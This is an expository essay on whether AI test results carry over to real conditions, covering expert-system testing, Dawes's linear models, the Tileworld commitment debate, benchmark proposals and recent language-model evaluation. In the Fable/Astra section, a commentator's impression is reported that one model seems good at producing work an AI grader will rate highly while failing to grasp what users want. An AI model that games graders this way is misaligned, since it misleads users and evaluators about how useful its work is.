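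Rushby wanted inference engines to have a testing mode that explored every successful path instead of stopping at the first. The expert-system tools of the time did not offer one, so he proposed repeating each test under every conflict-resolution policy as a substitute. Different policies may lead to different but equally acceptable answers, so someone still has to examine them. But the test shows the builder where the advice depends on the policy, which is hard to see from the rules.

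He also wanted the tests to exercise every rule at least once, and ideally to include cases in which each rule fires and cases in which it does not. He thought testers should spend less effort grading fairly good answers and more searching for implausible ones, which are quicker to recognise. He said the tests of R1 on 50 orders and MYCIN on ten cases seemed intended to show that a system could work well rather than to find out how often it worked badly.

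Engineers can test diagnostic systems for some machines without an expert, by using simulated faults, as Pearce did with his satellite rules. A computer can run thousands of these tests. No such simulation exists for most medical problems, but Rushby found a substitute that takes little effort in research by psychologists.

### Predicting grades by simple addition

The substitute is a linear model, which multiplies each piece of information by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the 1970s, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared such models with human judges on several tasks. According to Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the judges in one task were 41 graduate students at the University of Oregon. They predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten measures, such as test scores,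 college grades and ratings by other students. Rushby instead describes the judges as experts and places the students being assessed at Oregon.

The table shows how closely each method's predictions matched the actual grades. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Method of prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Human judges (average) | 0.37 |
| Linear models of the judges (average) | 0.43 |
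| Linear models with random weights (average) | 0.51 |
| Linear model with equal weights | 0.60 |
| Linear model with the best-fitting weights | 0.69 |

To model a judge, the researcher finds the weights that best reproduce that judge's predictions and uses them in place of the judge. The model can predict better than the judge it copies, which seems odd. Dawes at first thought this was because the model captured the judge's sound principles and left out the effects of tiredness, headaches and boredom.

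That explanation is incomplete, because it implies that weights taken from a judge should be better than random ones. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, describes having a research assistant build 10,000 models for each task with random weights, fixing only their direction so that a higher test score always raised the predicted grade. To Dawes's great surprise, these models did better on average than the models of the judges.

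The reason is that the exact weights matter much less than one would expect. Take two measures, X and Y, that are unrelated to each other. One model doubles the weight of X and the other doubles the weight of Y:

2X + Y and X + 2Y

Although each model gives more weight to a different measure, their predictions have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, as two measures of ability might, the correlation between the predictions rises to 0.93. Most sensible sets of weights therefore rank the students similarly. A human judge may have sensible weights in mind but apply them differently from one student to the next.

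The figure of 0.69 overstates how well the best-fitting model predicts grades, because the researchers tested the model on the same grades they had used to choose its weights. When they tested such weights on students whose grades had not been used to choose them, the correlation fell to 0.57, slightly below that of equal weights. Ninety students are too few to estimate ten weights reliably. Dawes recommends at least 15 to 20 students per weight.

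Graduate students may not be the best judges of other graduate students, but professionals had similar trouble. When 29 clinical psychologists used personality tests to tell two kinds of psychiatric patient apart, only five did better than a formula that gave the test scores equal weight. Bank loan officers came closest to an exception. They correctly predicted whether a firm would go bankrupt 74% of the time, compared with 72% for linear models of the same officers. But when another researcher rescaled the financial figures, most of the models beat their officers. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80% of the time.

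Dawes still saw a need for experts, because somebody has to know which measures are relevant and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. People are good at this but bad at combining the measures. In one study, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and recorded several features of each sample. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients would live, but a linear model using the recorded features did.

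Linear models work well only if an increase in each measure always shifts the expected outcome in the same direction, whatever the values of the others. Suppose each of two drugs helps a patient on its own but the combination is harmful. A linear model that gives each drug a positive weight will rate the combination above either drug alone. MYCIN had to choose combinations of drugs, so a simple sum could not have replaced it. Such a sum also leaves out the interactions between rules and evidence described earlier.

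For tasks that meet the condition, Rushby proposed using a linear model as a minimum standard. A complicated expert system is not worth having unless it clearly does better, especially since a weighted sum is much easier to predict.

He also suggested using the linear model to decide which test results an expert should see. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 cases, and the system and the linear model agree on 850. The expert examines the 150 disagreements and a random 50 of the agreements. This takes 200 judgements instead of 1,000, and the disagreements are likely to be the most revealing cases. But the system and the linear model may make some of the same mistakes. If the expert finds no errors among the 50 agreements, the limit of 5.8% still allows for about 50 errors among the 850.

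### Why MYCIN's exact numbers mattered little

The same insensitivity to weights may help to explain why the exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors made little difference. MYCIN used these factors throughout without the instability that Rushby had warned such numbers could cause.

MYCIN's way of combining evidence makes the result plausible. In the newspaper example, two factors of 0.6 combined to give 0.84. Two factors of 0.5 would give 0.75, and two of 0.7 would give 0.91. Such a change affects the advice only if it moves a conclusion across a threshold or past a rival, which will seldom happen when the evidence strongly favours one conclusion.

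One of the ten meningitis cases suggests that MYCIN could also tolerate some missing facts. The patient had purple spots on the skin, an important clue to meningococcal meningitis. Yu and colleagues say that if the doctor had overlooked the spots, MYCIN would still have recommended treating the patient for this disease, based on age and spinal fluid tests.

This evidence counts against the claim that all knowledge-based systems are fragile, but it concerns one system and mainly one kind of change. MYCIN generally applied all its relevant rules and combined their conclusions, so a single choice had little opportunity to distort the result. A system that commits to one rule at a time lacks this protection. MMU FDIR, for example, depended on the order of its rules, and nobody could have discovered this by adjusting numbers.

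## Whether results from test problems carry over to new conditions

The limits that a tester can calculate from a run of clean tests apply only to cases from the same source as the tests. R1's trial orders seem to have been easier than its later ones, and that was enough to make the forecast wrong. Developers often want to predict much more, such as how a robot will perform in a building busier than any it was tested in. In the early 1990s, planning researchers disagreed about whether experiments in a simplified world could support such predictions. Much of their argument concerned Tileworld, a small simulation.

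### Tiles, holes and a changing grid

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a test bed in which a simulated robot moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes and avoiding obstacles. The robot scores points for each hole it fills. Objects appear and disappear while it works, so a hole may vanish before the robot gets there.

Experimenters can adjust how quickly this world changes and how much the holes differ in difficulty and value. They can also adjust how the robot decides when to think and when to act. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesised that the best way to decide this depends largely on the environment.

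Phoenix simulated a real national park, but Tileworld does not resemble any practical task. Pollack explains in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that the designers deliberately gave up realism, "in the short run, at least", to get enough control for systematic experiments.

They most wanted to study filtering. A robot that filters commits itself to its current goals and ignores new options that would conflict with them, unless one looks important enough to override the filter. It will sometimes miss a better hole, but it spends less time deciding what to do while the world changes.

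### How firmly to keep to a plan

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this idea in a simplified Tileworld. They compared bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. Commitment helped, but an agent's performance also depended on how fast the world changed, how much the agent knew, and how likely its actions were to work.

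Pollack then repeated the experiment in a richer version of Tileworld. In the original, every goal was to fill a hole, and the score was the same however the robot did it, so the robot had little to reason about. The new robot also had to refuel and build stockpiles of tiles. It earned extra points for matching a tile's shape to the hole's, and it could carry several tiles at once but burned more fuel if it did.

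The experiment tested 14 degrees of commitment at each of 11 rates of change, with 51 trials per combination, or 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted long enough for the robot to move 80,000 squares. The table compares the most and least committed robots at some of these rates. The t value is the difference between their average scores divided by the uncertainty in that difference. Chance alone would produce a value above about 1.7 only 5% of the time.

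| Rate of change | t value in favour of commitment |
|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.7 |

The committed robot had the higher average at every rate, though not by an enormous amount, and at the two extremes the difference could easily be due to chance. Its advantage also rose and then fell, and more commitment stopped helping beyond a certain point.

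Pollack's explanation is that two costs grow as the world speeds up. There are more changes to think about, which favours the robot that ignores them. But the robot can complete a smaller share of the available tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. A simple formula shows how these costs could produce a peak:

advantage of commitment = changes per plan × (thinking time saved − chance of a better option × loss from missing it)

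Say that thinking about a change takes 3 units of time and that one change in 20 offers something better. With invented figures for the other quantities, the result might be:

| World | Changes per plan | Loss from missing a better option | Advantage of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 20 | 1 × (3 − 1) = 2 |
| Medium | 5 | 30 | 5 × (3 − 1.5) = 7.5 |
| Fast | 10 | 50 | 10 × (3 − 2.5) = 5 |

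Pollack expected similar competing influences in other settings, with the position of the peak depending on the two costs. Someone could test this prediction outside Tileworld.

### Hanks, Pollack and Cohen

Steve Hanks, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen debated the value of such experiments in *AI Magazine*, Vol. 14, No. 4 (1993). Hanks thought that two published studies of Tileworld agents did not by themselves amount to significant progress. Cohen quotes his reasons in *Ecological Validity* (1995). The agents had at most four basic actions and did not have to consider indirect effects. They had complete and perfect information, which they obtained without using any resources. Their goals all had the same form and did not interact strongly. According to Hanks, the planning method was feasible "only because the testbed is so simple".

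Hanks said that supporters of such experiments still had to argue that what they had learned by studying one aspect of the world in isolation would hold when the simplifications were removed. He did not conclude that the experiments were worthless.

Pollack defended Tileworld by arguing that a realistic environment has too many things going on at once. If a robot fails in a busy hospital, the cause could be its cameras, its planner or the people in the corridor. An abstract world lets researchers vary the one feature that interests them, and people working on many applications can use it because it isn't modelled on any particular one. From the filtering experiment, Pollack concluded only that filtering worked in Tileworld and so was worth investigating in more complex systems.

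Cohen defended controlled experiments but took Hanks's worry seriously. He denied that AI programs are too complicated to study this way, since psychologists run controlled experiments on people. An experimenter doesn't have to hold every factor constant, because the effects of most factors average out over a random sample of cases.

Psychologists had faced the same problem as AI researchers. Cohen quotes Ulric Neisser's 1976 criticism of experiments that flashed an image at people for a tiny fraction of a second. Nobody sees the world that way, so it was unclear what the results showed about normal perception. Cohen thought the best way to guard against this was to start from a research question that other people also wanted answered.

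This advice helps to prevent pointless experiments, but it does not answer Hanks's objection. A result can address an important question and still be true only in Tileworld. Cohen's recommendation that researchers model the causes of behaviour is a better answer, because a model lets them state the conditions under which a result should hold.

### The point of disagreement

All three accepted that Tileworld was very simple and that experiments in it could be well controlled. They disagreed about how much weight to give a result before anyone had tested it in a richer world. Pollack thought an effect found in isolation was a reasonable starting point and that researchers could add complications later. Hanks thought the complications might change the effect itself, so he saw little value in the experiment without an argument that they would not.

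The formula shows what Hanks had in mind. In Tileworld, the robot learns about every change for free. In a richer world, it might have to spend 1 unit of time looking around to notice each one. A committed robot that doesn't look saves this time too. But if one change in ten removes the hole it is heading for, and the wasted trip costs 40 units, its average loss from this is 4 units per change. In the medium world, the advantage of commitment becomes

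5 × (3 + 1 − 1.5 − 4) = −7.5

A strategy that was clearly better in the simple world is now clearly worse. The original experiment was sound, but commitment helped only because information took no effort to obtain, and an experimenter who never varied that effort could not have known this. Control engineers have the same difficulty with nonlinear systems.

Pollack's richer Tileworld partly meets the objection. Its goals no longer all had the same form, which removed one of the simplifications on Hanks's list, and commitment was still beneficial. However, none of the changes Pollack lists made information unreliable or made the agent use resources to get it. The result held in a slightly harder version of the same world, which is useful evidence but much less than Hanks asked for.

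### Noise with a pattern

Hanks worried that test beds were too easy. At the 1990 NASA workshop on benchmarks, David Chapman of Teleos Research argued that they could also be too hard. A conversation with Pollack inspired his paper, which appears in the notes edited by Drummond and colleagues.

Experimenters usually make a simulated world unpredictable by adding random events drawn from a uniform or other simple distribution. Chapman thought this misrepresented real uncertainty, most of which comes from an agent's lack of knowledge. Events that look random to the agent often follow complicated patterns, and sensible agents rely on these patterns even without understanding their causes.

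A delivery robot might find a certain door locked on one working day in five. If the door is locked at random, the robot can only try it and sometimes fail. If the caretaker locks it every Friday, a robot that notices the pattern can take another route on Fridays and never be held up. The door is locked equally often in both cases, but an experiment with random locking would show no benefit from learning about doors.

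Chapman therefore wanted researchers to study what makes action possible as well as what makes it difficult. His examples were Pengi (which he wrote with Phil Agre) and Sonja, two programs that played video games. The games were complex, uncertain and fast, but objects moved only a short distance in the time the program took to react. Most objects were irrelevant at any given moment, and the important ones were easy to spot, often because they were moving, so the programs did not need to represent most of the scene.

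Simplifying a world may remove these helpful features along with the difficulties. A planner that performs badly in a simulation might therefore do better in a real office, where people keep regular hours and leave things in their usual places. Chapman admitted that he could not say definitely which features his programs relied on without comparing many settings. If he was right, a test-bed score could overstate or understate how well a planner would do in real conditions, and making the simulation harder would not necessarily make it predict performance more reliably. He concluded that no single world could serve as an accurate benchmark, and that researchers needed a collection of worlds with a range of both difficulties and resources.

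A later proposal makes such a collection easier to produce. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues warn that researchers often tune a program that learns by trial and reward on a handful of environments, then report its best scores, which may not hold even in similar environments. They recommend problem generators with adjustable settings, so that researchers can evaluate a program across many variations. This guards against tuning to one version of a problem, but it covers only the kinds of variation the generator's designers anticipated. For example, a generator built to lock doors at random has no setting for locking them only on Fridays.

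### Measuring the range of tasks

At the same workshop, Jaime Carbonell, Tom Mitchell and Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University proposed instead to directly measure a system's ability to handle diverse tasks. They thought this ability was the strength of an intelligent system.

Their measure applies to a system together with a developer who knows how to instruct and reprogram it. Both may know the general subject in advance, but not the task or the required standard. They are timed from when they receive the task until the system performs it by itself to that standard. During this time, the developer can change the system in any way. The system's diversity is the set of tasks that it and its developer can complete in an acceptable time.

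The table gives invented times for two loading programs. If the limit is 10 hours, the specialised program can handle one of the three tasks and the general one can handle all three.

| New task | Specialised program | General program |
|---|---|---|
| Load a new model of aircraft | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Load a ship | 45 hours | 8 hours |
| Plan the work of the unloading crew | 80 hours | 9 hours |

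The specialised program would do better on an ordinary benchmark of aircraft loading. Carbonell, Mitchell and Newell accepted that such programs would do well where tasks were stable and varied only in ways known beforehand. They also acknowledged that counting all the development time against a single use is not always fair. If the specialised program loads 100 ships, its 45 hours of development average 27 minutes per ship.

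This proposal avoids much of the dispute over Tileworld, because it tests how well a system adapts to new tasks instead of inferring this from a simpler world. But the results also depend on the developer's skill, so a fair comparison needs equally skilled developers. Somebody also has to choose the subject and the tasks, and a system that can handle every kind of cargo may still be useless for diagnosing infections.

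The test bed that NASA's programme eventually produced shows how realism can limit the number of trials. Rosenschein and Kahn (1993), in *Intelligent Agent Architectures*, also treated intelligence as partly a matter of how many kinds of goal an agent can pursue and in how many situations. They built a physical robot with an arm, cameras and a terminal to serve customers at a parcel counter. Their timings for a sample agent cover 11 parcels dropped off and 10 picked up. Unlike Tileworld's agent, this robot had to deal with real errors of perception, but 21 transactions are far too few to find an effect like the one Pollack needed thousands of trials to trace.

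### Two models with the same index score

Current language models provide many more results for examining this question. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on an overall index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable led at its maximum setting but tied with Astra at 62 when run at a lower one.

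The two were further apart on some kinds of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments. Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks, so the comparison was not exact. Astra's pass rate on a set of legal assignments was more than twice Fable's.

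Users' opinions did not match these scores. Mowshowitz reports that most of the feedback on Astra was negative. He says the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing work an AI grader will rate highly. The legal assignments came with detailed briefs, which would hide a weakness in understanding vague requests. Work inside an organisation is often less clearly specified. Hanks's objection to Tileworld would also apply here, because the detailed briefs gave the model free information, as Tileworld did. But Mowshowitz's account is based on his own impressions and those of other users, not on an experiment.

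The index may still be useful for separating strong models from much weaker ones, and models with nearly equal scores are the hardest to tell apart. But the legal results show that nearly equal scores on a broad index are not enough to predict similar performance on a particular kind of work.

### Predicting success from measured abilities

A single score may predict badly because it mixes too many abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark. This figure alone does not help anyone predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, even if they know the problem is easy.

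Their method describes questions and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover features that affect success without requiring more ability. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a familiar one. The other is how much work the question contains. A model that gets 98% of simple additions right will get all ten in a list right only about 82% of the time, although the list requires no harder arithmetic.

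A language model rates what each question demands, from 0 for nothing to 5 or above, using written instructions with examples for every level. The model being tested then answers the questions, and its ability on each scale is estimated from how its success falls as the demand rises. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with four scales:

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
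| Ability of the model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Demand of the question | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. This would not show in the averages, which are 2.25 for the model's abilities and only 1.25 for the question's demands. A builder can also see from the comparison which ability to improve, which is often not possible from a statistical forecast, even a successful one.

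To predict more accurately, the researchers trained a second program, called an assessor, to estimate from a question's demands whether a particular model would answer it correctly. They tested this approach on 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The assessor predicted well for new questions from tasks it had been trained on, and less well for questions from entire tasks or benchmarks left out of its training. It did better than assessors that worked directly from the text of the questions, and its advantage was greatest on the unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

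Earlier assessors had the same weakness, but worse. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger language models were better at predicting success across several tasks, but their predictions did not generalise well to unfamiliar conditions. *PredictaBoard* (2025) tests this kind of generalisation as standard. Its baseline assessors learn from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, then predict results on new questions from it and on a different benchmark, BBH.

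These findings support part of each side's case. Some of what researchers learn from one set of tasks carries over to others, as Pollack hoped, and it carries over better when they describe the tasks by what they require. But accuracy falls on unfamiliar tasks, as Hanks would have expected. Even the unfamiliar benchmarks have clear questions and answers that someone can mark, so a forecast that holds from one benchmark to another has not yet been tested on something like a vague request from a colleague.

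### A test of the dispute

Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by making predictions before they see the results. For Tileworld, they would begin with Pollack's finding that the advantage of commitment rises and then falls as the world speeds up. They would measure how long agents take to think and how much they lose by missing opportunities in several quite different settings, such as a warehouse, a hospital and a simulated forest fire. From these measurements, they would predict the speed at which commitment should help most in each setting. Someone else should choose the settings, since a supporter of the theory might pick those most like Tileworld.

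If the peaks appeared roughly where predicted, the simplified experiment would have shown something general. If commitment was often harmful where the theory said it should help, Hanks would be right that the simplifications had produced the result. Undoing them one at a time, and then in pairs, would then show which were responsible.

The same approach would work for language models. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), a model reads a written description of a task and forecasts another model's score from 0 to 100, with a stated level of confidence, before anyone runs the test. Researchers could make two sets of forecasts like this for real work in organisations that had no part in designing the benchmarks, one using only a general index and the other using detailed ability profiles. If they used each set to predict which of two models would do better in each of ten organisations,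 guessing would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. The most informative cases would be pairs like Fable and Astra, for which the index predicts a tie.

The size of an effect may well not carry over to new conditions, even if its explanation does. Pollack's two costs could be the right ones to consider everywhere, yet the best degree of commitment could differ from one building to the next. The system's builder would then still have to take measurements in each new setting, but would know what to measure.
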